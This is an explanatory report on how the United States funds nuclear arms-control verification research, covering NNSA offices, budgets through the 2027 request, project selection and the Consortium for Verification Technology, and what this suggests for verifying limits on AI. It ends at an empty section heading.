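# How the United States funds arms-control verification research, and what that suggests for AI verification

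## What verification research is and who pays for it in the United States

Arms-control verification research develops and tests ways to check whether countries keep their agreements to limit weapons. Its products include seismic sensors that pick up underground nuclear tests, instruments that measure uranium enrichment inside a plant, and radiation detectors that inspectors might one day use to determine whether a sealed box holds a warhead. The United States has paid for this research since the 1960s, mostly at laboratories that the Department of Energy owns, and often when no treaty that would use the results was in prospect.

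Governments have a reason to pay for verification research that early, because a detector can take years to mature and a diplomatic opening may not last that long. But nobody knows in advance which weapons a future treaty will limit or how much access the other side will grant, so early research can easily produce methods that no negotiator needs. Some six decades of American nuclear verification research provide evidence on whether early funding is worthwhile. That evidence is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because anyone who wants to hold states or companies to limits on AI has to decide whether to pay for ways to check compliance before the limits exist.

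### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting evidence about what a party to an agreement is doing, with or without that party's cooperation. Verification means using that evidence to judge whether the party is keeping the agreement. People often use the words interchangeably, which hides the fact that research mostly improves monitoring.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, signed by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1987, shows the difference between monitoring and judging compliance. American inspectors monitored the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, and the treaty allowed them to x-ray large containers leaving the plant. Officials in Washington used this and other evidence to judge whether the Soviet Union was complying. *Verification Technologies* (1991), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, treats inspections as one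 part of a larger "verification regime". The regime also includes data exchanges, procedures for raising doubts about compliance, and "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors that a country operates on its own.

Under *22 USC 2577*, the Secretary of State must tell Congress how far the components of each arms-control agreement can be verified. *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) examines disputes under three US–Russian treaties and concludes that settling them often depended more on political considerations than technical ones. Better sensors can therefore narrow such disputes but may still leave them unresolved.

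### Three technical tasks

Verifying nuclear agreements poses three technical problems: detecting nuclear explosions, accounting for nuclear material, and confirming that an object is a warhead or that a warhead has been dismantled. Treaties have created steady demand for solutions to only the first two.

The test-ban treaties depended on detecting explosions, and their terms followed what sensors could do. According to the National Research Council's *Monitoring Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005), on-site inspection was the central technical issue in the 1958 talks on a complete test ban, and the parties never agreed on how many inspections to allow or how to conduct them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 avoided the problem by banning tests everywhere except underground, since each side could detect an atmospheric test from outside the other's territory. The Threshold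 Test Ban Treaty of 1974 capped underground tests at 150 kilotons, which governments then thought was the smallest yield they could identify with confidence from a distance. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would ban all nuclear explosions. It has never entered into force, but its preparatory organisation in Vienna had certified 302 monitoring stations and laboratories by November 2020.

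The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, requires countries without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors account for declared uranium and plutonium to check that it stays in peaceful use, and they are supposed to give timely warning if any goes missing. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed the extent of Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency gained the right to inspect suspected sites as well as declared ones, though only in countries that accept an additional protocol. The IAEA lacks the money and staff for a large research programme of its own, so it relies on member states for research support, and the United States has historically given the most.

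No treaty between Washington and Moscow has ever required inspectors to establish that an object is a nuclear warhead, or to follow one through dismantlement. The National Research Council's explanation is that warheads are small, easy to hide and secret. Negotiators therefore counted the missiles, launchers and bombers that would carry them. The SALT agreements of the 1970s took this approach, as did the START I treaty of 1991, which assigned a set number of "accountable" weapons to each type of missile or aircraft. The INF Treaty required both sides to destroy a class of missiles but let them return the warheads to storage. New START, whose five-year extension ran to February 2026, capped deployed warheads as well as delivery vehicles. Its inspectors counted the reentry vehicles, the casings that hold warheads, on selected missiles and checked that objects declared non-nuclear were in fact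 non-nuclear, but they did not confirm that the reentry vehicles held genuine warheads.

Governments have come close to going further. In March 1997 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed on a framework for a START III treaty that would include measures on warhead inventories and destruction, but a disagreement over missile defence kept formal negotiations from starting. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 limited deployed warheads but had no monitoring provisions. The one precedent for observing dismantlement is unusual. Ukraine, which returned its Soviet warheads to Russia in the 1990s, won the right to send three-man teams to watch them being dismantled there. The observers were reportedly former Soviet officers who already knew the weapons, so the hardest part of the problem, convincing an outsider without revealing the design, hardly arose.

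Explosion detection and material accounting have had users for decades, so research on warhead confirmation is the clearest American case of funding verification before a treaty exists.

### Who pays and who does the work

Each year, Congress generally authorises funding for verification research in a defence act and provides it in a separate act for energy and water programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026). The money goes to the NNSA, a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department of Energy whose largest job is maintaining the American stockpile of nuclear weapons. The NNSA also pays for most of the research on how to check other countries' warheads, which is practical because few other places have the materials and expertise.

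Two NNSA offices matter most for verification research. Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation Research and Development (DNN R&D, or NA-22) pays mainly for early research. The Nonproliferation and Arms Control programme (NPAC) gets instruments ready for use, works with the IAEA and supports American negotiators. NPAC also reviews export licences and helps with civil nuclear cooperation agreements, so only part of its budget goes to verification. The National Academies' *Nuclear Proliferation and Arms Control Monitoring, Detection, and Verification* (2021), an expert review that Congress ordered, compared the main research budgets outside the intelligence agencies and found that DNN R&D's was more than ten times as large as any other.

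Most of the research takes place at the national laboratories, including Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore, Sandia and Oak Ridge. The Department of Energy owns them, but contractors run nearly all of them and employ their scientists. The University of California ran Los Alamos and Livermore for decades, and NNSA's nonproliferation budget still includes money for the pensions of the university's former employees there. A small share of the research money goes to university consortia, which are groups of universities and partner laboratories that DNN R&D funds for five years at a time.

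Several other federal bodies have a part:

- The State Department leads arms-control diplomacy, judges compliance and gives small sums of seed money for verification research.
- The Defense Department, which the current administration calls the Department of War, supplies treaty inspectors and runs the Air Force network that listens for nuclear explosions.
- The intelligence agencies collect evidence by national technical means and pay for some research of their own.
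- The Department of Homeland Security works on detecting smuggled nuclear material, a neighbouring problem with similar instruments.
- The staff of the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy and defence forum, usually leads the process that sets arms-control policy and prepares instructions for negotiators.

A hypothetical example shows how NNSA's two offices divide the work. Suppose a physicist at a consortium university thinks of a new crystal for detecting neutrons, and believes that a briefcase-sized counter built around it could check how much plutonium a sealed canister holds. DNN R&D pays for her to work out the theory and test a small sample on campus. It then pays a national laboratory to build a prototype and test it on plutonium, which the university does not have. Engineers measure this progress on a nine-step scale of technology readiness, from paper studies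 to equipment proven in actual use, and DNN R&D mostly funds steps one to four.

NPAC takes over around step five. Its engineers make the imaginary counter rugged, write a procedure for it and let IAEA staff try it out. If the agency adopts the counter, an inspector eventually carries it into a plant. A treaty between two rivals would add another hurdle, because the inspected country must accept the device. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that both the Soviet Union and American export-control authorities had to approve a real neutron detector that American inspectors were to use under the INF Treaty.

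Projects do not always reach the end of this path. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2017), an audit by Congress's spending watchdog, describes an imaging device that NPAC developed for inspecting warheads under a possible future agreement. No agreement had yet called for it, but NNSA officials told the auditors that the agency's own sites were using the imager to compile reference data on nuclear weapons, which might later help with verification. By contrast, DNN R&D takes satellite sensors for nuclear explosions all the way from research to finished hardware, because the military has precise requirements and a delivery schedule.

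### From the 1960s to the present office

GAO dates the government's nonproliferation research to the mid-1960s and says it has continued since then under a series of programme names. The early research was closely tied to the test bans. The satellite system still used to detect nuclear detonations began operating in the 1960s to monitor treaties, and only later was it also used to warn the military of an attack. The Defense Department had its own test-detection programme, Project Vela, in those years.

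By 1990 the Department of Energy's Office of Arms Control and the Pentagon's Defense Nuclear Agency managed most of the research on cooperative monitoring, meaning methods that need the other side's consent. They had agreed that Energy would sponsor basic research and development while Defense took on technologies ready for test and evaluation, much like the present split between DNN R&D and NPAC. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency had a legal mandate to coordinate everyone's research, but by then it had less than $0.5 million a year for outside research and little influence over the others' work.

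Congress created NNSA in a 1999 defence law, and the agency began work in 2000. Its research office was called Nonproliferation and Verification R&D before it became DNN R&D. The work stayed at the national laboratories through all these changes, and it continued after the collapse of the Soviet Union, whose weapons had been its main focus.

### Standing funding

Standing funding is public money that Congress renews each year for a capability, whether or not anyone is negotiating a treaty. The opposite is money provided because of a particular treaty. For example, the United States set up its On-Site Inspection Agency in January 1988, a month after signing the INF Treaty, and would have had no reason to do so without the treaty.

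The Office of Technology Assessment found that in 1990 the Defense Nuclear Agency sorted its verification research spending by agreement, with separate amounts for START, conventional forces in Europe, chemical weapons and the threshold test ban. The Department of Energy sorted most of its spending by technical task, such as seismic monitoring, satellites or radiation detection. Funding for a specific treaty can begin before the treaty is signed, as it did for START, which was still under negotiation at the time. But that funding loses its justification if the talks fail, whereas funding for a task like radiation detection keeps its justification because it isn't tied to one treaty.

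Standing funding is money that Congress must approve each year and is expected to keep renewing, under rules that let programmes plan ahead. *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*, the Department of Energy's budget request for fiscal 2027, would keep the money available until NNSA spends it, and includes projections for the research office to 2031. It also includes refurbishing a test facility at Pantex, the Texas plant where NNSA assembles and dismantles warheads, so that staff can practise monitoring warheads for future treaties. Congress had already endorsed such preparation in a 1989 provision of the U.S. Code, which directed the government to collect verification information on "proposed, prospective, and potential" treaties as well as current ones, and to support relevant research.

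The main argument for steady funding comes from the National Academies committee, which warned that large swings drive away talent, raise total costs and make it harder to deliver a technology when it is needed. The warning was an expert judgement made alongside a request for more money, and the chapter does not measure the losses. The Office of Technology Assessment added that seemingly remote arms-control measures can move into serious negotiation faster than the government expects, and that a new monitoring technique may itself make a limit worth proposing.

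A participant in the INF and START policy work raised the objection with the same office, saying that some of the laboratories' analytical studies were developed in isolation and proposed ideas that policy officials already knew to be unworkable. The participant did grant that some of the ideas were useful. Cost, intrusiveness and the other side's likely reaction all shape a verification regime, and scientists working years ahead of a negotiation can only guess at them. This supports closer contact between researchers and officials at least as much as it supports delaying the research.

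Most of what DNN R&D pays for does not depend on a treaty, which also complicates treating the American programme as a test of early funding. The Department of Energy describes the office's work as monitoring foreign nuclear programmes "independently of treaties or agreements", and lists warfighting and intelligence among the missions it serves. The National Academies found that the office concentrates on what the United States can detect alone, with only some of its research meant for cooperative safeguards or arms control. A seismic method that exposes a secret test is useful to the Air Force with or without a test ban, but an instrument that lets a Russian inspector confirm an American warhead without learning its design is much less useful if no treaty is ever agreed.

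## How much is spent and how research topics are chosen

Congress gave DNN R&D, NNSA's research office, $808.8 million for fiscal 2026, and the Department of Energy has asked for $819.0 million for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. Both figures are much more than the United States spends on research into verifying treaties, because most of the money pays for watching foreign nuclear programmes from a distance, building satellite sensors and keeping nuclear skills alive at the laboratories. The department publishes no separate figure for research on checking warheads. The closest available figure, from an audit, is $18.0 million in total for fiscal 2012 to 2015.

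### Spending since 1998

The research programme received about $1.2 billion in fiscal 1998 to 2002, according to an August 2002 GAO audit. Funding averaged $218 million a year through 2001, then rose to about $323 million in 2002. Nearly 75% of the five-year total went to Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore, the three laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and about 14% went to ten other sites. GAO's 2017 audit found that DNN R&D had obligated, or legally committed, more than $1 billion to 420 projects in fiscal 2012 to 2015. The same three laboratories, together with Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, managed the projects that received the largest share of that money.

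| Fiscal year | Amount | What the figure counts | Per year in 2025 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2001 | $218 million a year | Programme funding, average | about $415 million |
| 2002 | $323 million | Programme funding | about $580 million |
| 2012–2015 | $1.06 billion in all, or $265 million a year | Money committed to projects | about $365 million |
| 2025 | $777.9 million | Enacted budget | $778 million |
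| 2026 | $808.8 million | Enacted budget | not adjusted |
| 2027 | $819.0 million | Request | not adjusted |

The right-hand column is a rough conversion using US consumer prices, and research costs may have risen at a different rate. By this measure, the office had nearly 90% more money in 2025 than in an average year around the turn of the century. The dip in 2012–2015 may not be real, because GAO counted only money committed to individual projects, which can be less than an office's total budget.

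Since then, the office has also taken on the Nonproliferation Stewardship Program, which preserves nuclear expertise at the laboratories. The program does not appear in GAO's breakdown for 2012–2015 but received $124.9 million in 2025. Without it, the real increase since 1998–2001 falls to a little under 60%.

Budget records show that funding for this research continued under presidents of both parties, including in years when nobody was negotiating a treaty that needed it. Shifts between budget lines also show an administration's priorities. But officials write budget requests before the work happens, and they write them to win funding, so a reader cannot learn from them whether an instrument worked or whether anyone wanted to use it.

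Projections for later years are even weaker evidence. The department projects that DNN R&D will grow to $886.5 million by 2031, but it adds exactly 2% each year to the total and every line within it. That looks like a standard allowance for inflation and probably doesn't reflect a judgement about how much research the country will need.

These sums are small by NNSA's standards. The Congressional Research Service puts the agency's 2027 request at $32.80 billion, of which $27.44 billion is for nuclear weapons. The proposed increase for weapons, $7.06 billion, is more than eight times DNN R&D's budget. Research did better than some other programmes in the nonproliferation account. The administration proposed a 1% rise for DNN R&D and a 26% cut for the programme that secures radioactive material and stops smuggling.

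### What the 2027 request would pay for

The request divides DNN R&D's money into four lines. NPAC, the NNSA programme that does applied verification work, has a separate line for monitoring and verification. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Budget line | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation detection | 305.7 | 300.0 | 296.2 |
| Nuclear detonation detection | 309.5 | 309.0 | 318.4 |
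| Forensics | 37.8 | 37.8 | 30.0 |
| Nonproliferation Stewardship Program | 124.9 | 162.0 | 174.4 |
| DNN R&D total | 777.9 | 808.8 | 819.0 |
| NPAC monitoring and verification | 118.1 | 102.8 | 104.0 |

Proliferation detection means looking for signs that another country is producing nuclear material or building weapons. The same budget line pays for equipment to intercept smuggled material, replacements for dangerous radioactive sources, and general research that several agencies might use. The general research includes training AI models on the large amounts of data that the office's programmes produce.

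Detonation detection covers satellite sensors, seismic research and methods of finding the radioactive particles that a nuclear test releases. Much of this work is manufacturing. NNSA officials told GAO that about 90% of the money for space-based detection in 2012–2015, or roughly $280 million, went to production. That was more than a quarter of everything DNN R&D committed to projects in those years. The 2027 request does not separate production from research, but building sensor payloads on a schedule agreed with the US Space Force is still the first task for the year under this budget line. The proposed increase of $9.4 million would speed up work on detecting small underground tests that a country tries to hide.

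Forensics research, which tries to trace intercepted nuclear material or the debris of an explosion to its source, would lose about a fifth of its budget.

The Nonproliferation Stewardship Program accounts for all of the office's net growth since 2025. Its budget would be $49.5 million higher in 2027 than in 2025, while the other three budget lines together would fall by $8.4 million. The Department of Energy justifies the programme by citing the decline of American weapons and nuclear-fuel work since the Cold War. Few laboratory staff now have hands-on experience of enriching uranium, handling plutonium or developing and testing weapons, and people without that experience will find it harder to recognise the traces of a secret foreign plant.

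Much of the stewardship money therefore goes on places to practise. The 2027 plans include:

- a testbed where staff learn to operate uranium enrichment equipment;
- working equipment for uranium conversion, the chemical step before enrichment, with a pilot scheme for passing on what experienced staff know;
- a second testbed, for making uranium components on a small scale;
- an upgrade to a classified supercomputer at Oak Ridge that models enrichment by gas centrifuge;
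- a fourth group of trainees in a scheme for future technical leaders.

Stewardship is the purest form of standing funding, since it pays for skills before anyone has a particular instrument or treaty in mind. It may well help a future verification effort, because someone who has run a uranium plant can more easily design an inspection of one. But counting stewardship as verification research means including the cost of maintaining a whole profession.

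NPAC's $104.0 million for monitoring and verification is closer to treaty work, but it also funds a wide range of activities. Part of it supports IAEA safeguards in 190 countries, and part pays for establishing what remains of Iran's nuclear programme after American military operations there. It also supports chemical weapons monitoring, a uranium enrichment platform for testing safeguards instruments, and preparation for future arms-control agreements.

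Together, DNN R&D's request and this NPAC line come to $923.0 million, which is about the largest reasonable figure for verification research. Excluding stewardship, forensics and detonation detection leaves about $400 million that could concern warheads. (Detonation detection serves test-ban treaties, but it does not help an inspector check a warhead.) That $400 million also has to cover the search for secret weapons plants, anti-smuggling work, IAEA safeguards and work on Iran.

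The request offers no way to narrow the figure further. NPAC has a subprogramme called Nuclear Verification, but it reports its spending under three broader headings that cut across its subprogrammes. GAO was able to give more detail for 2012–2015:

| Field of work, 2012–2015 | Projects | Money committed ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Space-based detonation detection | 45 | 313.4 |
| Ground-based detonation detection | 29 | 59.1 |
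| Forensics | 21 | 25.1 |
| Detection of weapons and material production | 92 | 195.0 |
| Nuclear weapons and material security | 133 | 156.8 |
| Enabling capabilities | 75 | 107.1 |
| Accounts run directly by the two area directors | 25 | 204.2 |
| NPAC safeguards | 72 | 55.2 |
| NPAC verification | 19 | 18.0 |
| Total | 511 | 1,133.9 |

NPAC's verification projects received 1.6% of the total, or about $4.5 million a year. The same group also developed ways to disable nuclear facilities in countries of concern, so not all of this was warhead work. DNN R&D did treaty-related research too, mostly under "nuclear weapons and material security", a field that also covered tools for guarding and intercepting nuclear material. If all the money in that field had gone to treaty verification, the field and NPAC's projects together would have made up only about 15% of the total. That isn't a firm ceiling,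 because GAO did not break down the directors' accounts by subject. But the true share for verifying limits on weapons was probably well below 15%, because the field served many other purposes.

### How a proposal becomes a project

National laboratories compete for most of this money every year. GAO found in 2017 that DNN R&D and NPAC followed much the same five steps to choose projects. The details may have changed since, and GAO's description does not cover the newer stewardship programme.

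1. NNSA officials write down what they need. They start from national policy documents such as the Nuclear Posture Review, in which an administration sets out its nuclear weapons policy. NPAC also draws on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards agreements and the IAEA's long-term research plan. After consulting other agencies, DNN R&D's officials turn the policy into "goals, objectives, and requirements" documents, and match each document with a technology roadmap that gives detailed technical targets. NPAC writes similar "needs documents".

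2. Each programme invites proposals. DNN R&D usually does so in mid-October and publishes weighted criteria to the laboratories, including relevance to its mission, scientific merit and budget. NPAC sends out its calls in spring. Its safeguards group lists criteria such as cost-effectiveness and the chance of deployment. Its verification group describes its goals and technical interests but gives no explicit criteria.

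3. Laboratory scientists reply with short, informal proposals known as white papers. DNN R&D aims to answer within two weeks and grades each paper hot, warm or cold. A hot paper is one that officials very much want to see developed, a warm one needs a change of focus, and a cold one goes no further. NPAC uses a similar ranking but takes between two and a half and three and a half months.

4. The scientists revise the hot and warm papers and submit them as formal proposals.

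5. NNSA officials pick the winners after hearing from laboratory officials, other agencies and likely users. They then send those agencies and users a ranked list of the projects that will receive money. A project generally lasts about three years.

The requirements documents matter most, because every proposal has to show which requirement it would meet. Suppose physicists at Los Alamos want to build the hypothetical counter from the previous section, the one for plutonium in sealed canisters. If the current requirements include better IAEA safeguards but little about warhead inspections, the team has a strong reason to present the counter as a safeguards instrument.

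That choice would affect the design. A safeguards inspector is supposed to see how much plutonium a canister holds, but the owner of a warhead would want to keep that number secret. A counter for warheads would therefore need an information barrier, which is hardware and software that measure a secret object and show the inspector only an agreed result, such as pass or fail. Adding one later could require redesigning much of the instrument.

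Tying projects to requirements partly answers the old complaint that laboratories work in isolation. In 2002 GAO found that the programme lacked a formal process for identifying users' needs in two of its three research areas. The drawback is that research now tends to follow current policy. None of the five steps requires a treaty, but a topic needs support from a policy document or a user. Warhead confirmation is at a disadvantage because no inspectors are in the field asking for better equipment to do it.

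Some of DNN R&D's work falls outside this system. The "enabling capabilities" field has no requirements document because its projects may serve several missions. The satellite-sensor work, which took 27.6% of the money in GAO's count, is not part of the annual competition because it supplies hardware to the agencies that operate the detection system. The laboratories also have a say in the outcome of a competition they enter, although GAO made no recommendation about this.

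Outsiders can follow the procedure but not the reasoning behind particular choices. GAO reported in 2011 that the office measured its progress against a classified requirements document. When GAO reviewed the office again in 2017, readers still could not understand the published progress figures without documents that were either classified or marked "official use only", a label for unclassified information that the government withholds from the public. NNSA replied that the main users of those figures were its own managers, who know the requirements, and that it gave the White House budget office a fuller explanation. Most of that explanation was also restricted. The public therefore cannot tell how highly the office ranks warhead verification against its other needs, or whether the ranking has changed.

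The timetable also depends on Congress. The October call comes about two weeks after the fiscal year begins, often before Congress has settled the budget. Officials told GAO that they tended to delay the call until they had a clearer idea of the money and direction they would get. In one recent round, two-year budget deals disrupted their plans so much that they rewrote the call before sending it to the laboratories.

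### The turn to independent monitoring

DNN R&D describes its purpose differently now than it did a decade ago. In 2017 GAO listed "transparent nuclear reductions" among the aims of the office's proliferation detection work, and one of its fields developed tools for "treaty monitoring and verification". NNSA's fiscal 2017 budget request included a progress measure for that field that covered monitoring of warheads and chain of custody. Chain of custody means keeping continuous track of an item so that nobody can swap it for another.

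The nearest equivalent field in the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request is called Nuclear Weapons Monitoring and Counterterrorism. Its stated aim is "independent nuclear monitoring capabilities", which fits the office's wider emphasis on monitoring that doesn't need a treaty.

DNN R&D's research topics have changed less than this wording suggests. It still plans to study how to monitor the assembly, transport, storage and dismantlement of foreign warheads, which are the stages a warhead treaty would probably cover. But it now wants to observe these stages without the other country's consent.

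Independent and cooperative monitoring tend to need different instruments, so progress on one kind may do little to improve the other. A sensor for independent monitoring usually has to work from far away, and it may be most useful if the other side doesn't know what it can detect. An inspection instrument can sit next to the warhead, but the host country has to examine it and be satisfied that it will not reveal the warhead's design.

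Changes in budget language are weak evidence that the laboratories' work has changed. Officials choose words that suit the administration in power, and the National Academies had already found in 2021 that the office concentrated on what the United States could detect alone. The 2027 wording may only describe an existing priority more openly. The office's plans also still include treaties, as the detonation detection budget line lists monitoring test-ban treaties among its missions.

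NPAC is now mainly responsible for preparing for new arms-control treaties. According to the department, the programme "maintains technical readiness to negotiate and implement future arms control agreements" and is developing approaches for possible agreements with "Russia, China or others". It is also working on how to monitor novel kinds of weapon and acquiring realistic training objects so that technical experts can practise warhead monitoring.

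This effort includes a test building at Pantex, the Pantex Monitoring and Verification Test Facility. NPAC plans to complete a significant refurbishment of the building in 2027, and would use it to run exercises and to test and demonstrate warhead-monitoring methods. Pantex suits this work because it is a working dismantlement plant and resembles the sites that inspectors might one day visit. The department gives no cost for the refurbishment, which is funded from NPAC's $104.0 million budget line.

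NPAC relies on others for early research, so if DNN R&D spends its early-stage money mainly on independent monitoring, NPAC could end up with a well-equipped test facility and few new inspection methods to try in it. The university consortia might supply some, because DNN R&D still funds their basic research.

### What Congress has decided for 2027

Congress had not passed a full-year budget for 2027 by early December 2026. Government agencies were running on a stopgap law, which President Trump signed on 3 September, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). The law lasts until 11 December and keeps most programmes at their 2026 level. For DNN R&D that means roughly $808.8 million a year, unless one of the law's exceptions applies.

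Congressional committees disagree about future funding. The Congressional Research Service reports that the armed services committees of both chambers would authorise the full $2.39 billion requested for the nonproliferation account, which contains DNN R&D and NPAC. The House Appropriations Committee, whose bill would provide the money, approved only $2.08 billion in May, 13% less than the request. The committee said it wanted to make other countries less dependent on the United States and to narrow the programme that secures radioactive material, but its bill would also cut many other nonproliferation programmes. The research service gives no separate House figure for DNN R&D.

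The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its own draft on 12 November. It would give NNSA as a whole more than the House bill would, according to Defense Daily's *Senate Energy & Water Draft Would Spend More Than House on NNSA*. A final decision may still be months away. By late November the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none, according to the law firm Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House budget office has since sent Congress a list of the exceptions it would want in a stopgap funding bill lasting until 31 March 2027. A stopgap of that length would leave the final figures to a new Congress under Democratic control.

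Delays like this are common. President Trump signed the law containing the 2026 energy and water budget on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Such delays are inconvenient for a research office that plans its projects in October, but standing funding lets an established programme continue, because a stopgap mostly repeats the previous year's budget. A programme with no budget the year before would need an exception.

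NNSA has also asked to end a $100 million budget line called Academic Programs, which is part of the weapons account. DNN R&D funds the verification consortia, so ending that line would not cut their funding. The Department of Energy plans to keep supporting four of them in 2027, three through proliferation detection and one through forensics, where it will award a new consortium.

Congress may not accept the Academic Programs cut. The House Appropriations Committee described the change as a realignment of university work towards the needs of the weapons programme, and said it expected NNSA to preserve relevant university research and the supply of trained people. The Senate Armed Services Committee's bill would authorise more for Academic Programs than NNSA requested. If the budget line does disappear, the consortia could still be affected, since they probably draw on many of the same university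 departments and students.

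## What the university consortia were paid to do and what they produced

In 2014 DNN R&D awarded $25 million to a group of universities, the Consortium for Verification Technology (CVT), to develop ways of verifying nuclear treaties. Over five years CVT trained more than 290 students, published over a hundred papers and tested its instruments on weapons-usable material. DNN R&D now funds four university consortia with a total of about $20 million a year, and none of them focuses mainly on treaty verification.

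The change matters to NPAC, which relies on others for early research on warhead inspection. It also shows that standing funding does not guarantee continued research on a particular topic. The government has paid for university consortia since 2011, but what they study has shifted from one round of awards to the next.

### How a consortium award works

DNN R&D issues an open call, and universities form teams to bid. Each team has a lead university and several national laboratories as partners. A winning team receives a cooperative agreement, a type of grant under which the agency stays involved in the work. The agreement is usually worth $5 million a year for five years.

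The most recent call, NNSA's *Nuclear Science and Engineering Consortium for Nonproliferation* (2025), was open only to universities and did not require them to contribute their own money. NNSA posted it in January 2025, closed it in April and announced the winner, a group led by the University of California, Berkeley, in December. The group held its kickoff meeting on 24 March 2026, according to PNNL's *National Nuclear Security Administration University Consortia*.

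Universities do the basic research and the laboratories develop what works, as in the earlier example of the plutonium counter. NNSA (2023) set out this division of labour when it announced a consortium for nuclear forensics.

The laboratories also help to train the students. In Berkeley's consortium, every fellow has a laboratory mentor as well as an academic adviser, and must attend a summer programme at a laboratory and a short course on nuclear policy. Students can also work with material that no campus could hold. *NCERC Provides Unique Opportunities for University Student Researchers* describes a week of measurements that Los Alamos staff organised in July 2023 for five students and a faculty member, on plutonium or highly enriched uranium in the most strictly guarded category.

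If CVT had divided its $5 million a year equally among twelve universities, each would have received a little over $400,000 a year, enough for only a few students and some equipment.

### The Consortium for Verification Technology

NNSA issued the call in May 2013 and announced on 31 March 2014 that a group led by the University of Michigan had won the award, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA Announces Recipient of $25 Million Grant to Improve Nuclear Arms Control*. The consortium counts its output from September 2014, sixteen months after the call.

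The thirteen original universities were Michigan, MIT, Princeton, Columbia, Duke, Yale, North Carolina State, Pennsylvania State, Oregon State, Florida, Hawaii, Illinois and Wisconsin. Pennsylvania State was no longer listed by 2017. Nine national laboratories took part, including the three that design American nuclear weapons.

CVT divided its work into six areas:

- gaps in the verification of existing and proposed treaties, led from Princeton;
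- nuclear data and methods for analysing measurements, led from Michigan;
- instruments for plants that inspectors are allowed to enter, also led from Michigan;
- detection of secret plants and nuclear explosions, led from Hawaii;
- disarmament verification, led from MIT;
- education and outreach, led from Michigan.

In *CVT Year 1 Accomplishments*, the consortium's director, Pozzi (2015), matched the technical areas to treaties. Instruments for accessible plants would serve the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a proposed ban on producing material for weapons. Explosion detection would serve the test-ban treaty, and disarmament verification would serve future agreements that limit warheads themselves.

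Sara Pozzi, a nuclear engineer at Michigan, ran the CVT consortium with an assistant director, a chief scientist and a project manager from the same university. The lead researchers from all the universities formed a board. A separate outside advisory board had five members in 2018, four from national laboratories and one from Michigan. None of the five was then at the State Department, NPAC or the IAEA, the bodies most likely to negotiate or carry out inspections. CVT consulted the IAEA about the agency's needs, so the advisory board's membership doesn't prove that the researchers were cut off from users. But CVT's formal advice came mainly from the organisations that would develop the technology further and hire the students.

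Laboratories and universities exchanged people. By 2018 CVT had arranged 81 student internships at laboratories, some of which lasted a year or two while students prepared their theses. It had also awarded 22 fellowships that sent laboratory scientists to campuses, typically for a week or two. One Sandia scientist spent eight days at Michigan and taught half of a short class on risk analysis in arms control, according to the *Consortium for Verification Technology Fellowship Report*. In 2017 two scientists from Livermore and Sandia taught an entire Michigan course on dismantling nuclear weapons.

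The laboratories were open about wanting to recruit. Sandia National Laboratories (2017) listed its nonproliferation groups under the words "We want you!" in its slides for a CVT workshop.

### People, papers and instruments

By the end of March 2018, 260 students and postdoctoral researchers had taken part, according to the Consortium for Verification Technology's *CVT Newsletter, Summer 2018* (2018). Pozzi explains in *The Consortium for Verification Technology Model for University and National Laboratory Collaboration* that the consortium fully funded 94 of them, called "fellows", while the other 166, called "associates", received most of their funding from elsewhere. The graduate students included 40 fellows and 133 associates.

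Of the 260, 64 had graduated or moved on: 19 with bachelor's degrees, 11 with master's degrees, 23 with doctorates, and 11 postdocs. The consortium's target was more than 80 graduates by the end of the award. According to a later University of Michigan announcement, *Nuclear nonproliferation* (2019), CVT trained over 290 students, and more than 40 PhDs and postdocs went on to laboratories, industry, government and academia. The figure of 40 doesn't separate out laboratory hires, so it cannot show how well CVT supplied the laboratories.

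The newsletter also lists 138 journal articles, but this is an overcount because at least eight appear twice. Others have little to do with nuclear treaties, including one on electronic health records and another on Twitter hashtags. A few came out before September 2014, including a paper in *Nature* on checking warheads, so CVT's money is very unlikely to have paid for the research. Long publication lists like this one often include everything a group of professors was doing at the time. Even without the duplicates and these other articles, more than a hundred would remain.

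Judging by their titles, about eight of the articles are about inspecting warheads, and far more are about radiation detectors, nuclear data or monitoring explosions. CVT covered treaty verification as a whole, and most of what it published would help with kinds of monitoring that already had users.

The clearest example of a transition, the handover of a technology to a user, is a neutron counter for measuring nuclear material. A nucleus releases several neutrons almost at once when it splits, so an inspector can estimate how much material is present by counting how often neutrons arrive together. Many existing counters use helium-3, a scarce gas. CVT's version used materials that flash when a neutron hits them. The 2018 newsletter describes the counter in a picture caption as proven and "being adopted by the IAEA". This is the consortium's own claim, and it does not show whether inspectors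 ever used the device in a plant.

Other projects reached the stage of prototypes and trials:

- Michigan researchers and their partners took imaging detectors to a secure facility in Nevada for what Pozzi calls the first university-led experiments there on the most strictly guarded nuclear material.
- Oregon State built prototype detectors for radioactive xenon, a gas that can leak from an underground nuclear test.
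- Columbia's seismologists examined a claim that North Korea had conducted a small nuclear test in May 2010.
- A Hawaii group built a phone app that detects infrasound, which is sound too low for people to hear, and studied the 2015 explosion at the port of Tianjin in China.

CVT also developed several experimental ways to confirm warheads, which are its most distinctive technical legacy.

### The consortia before and since

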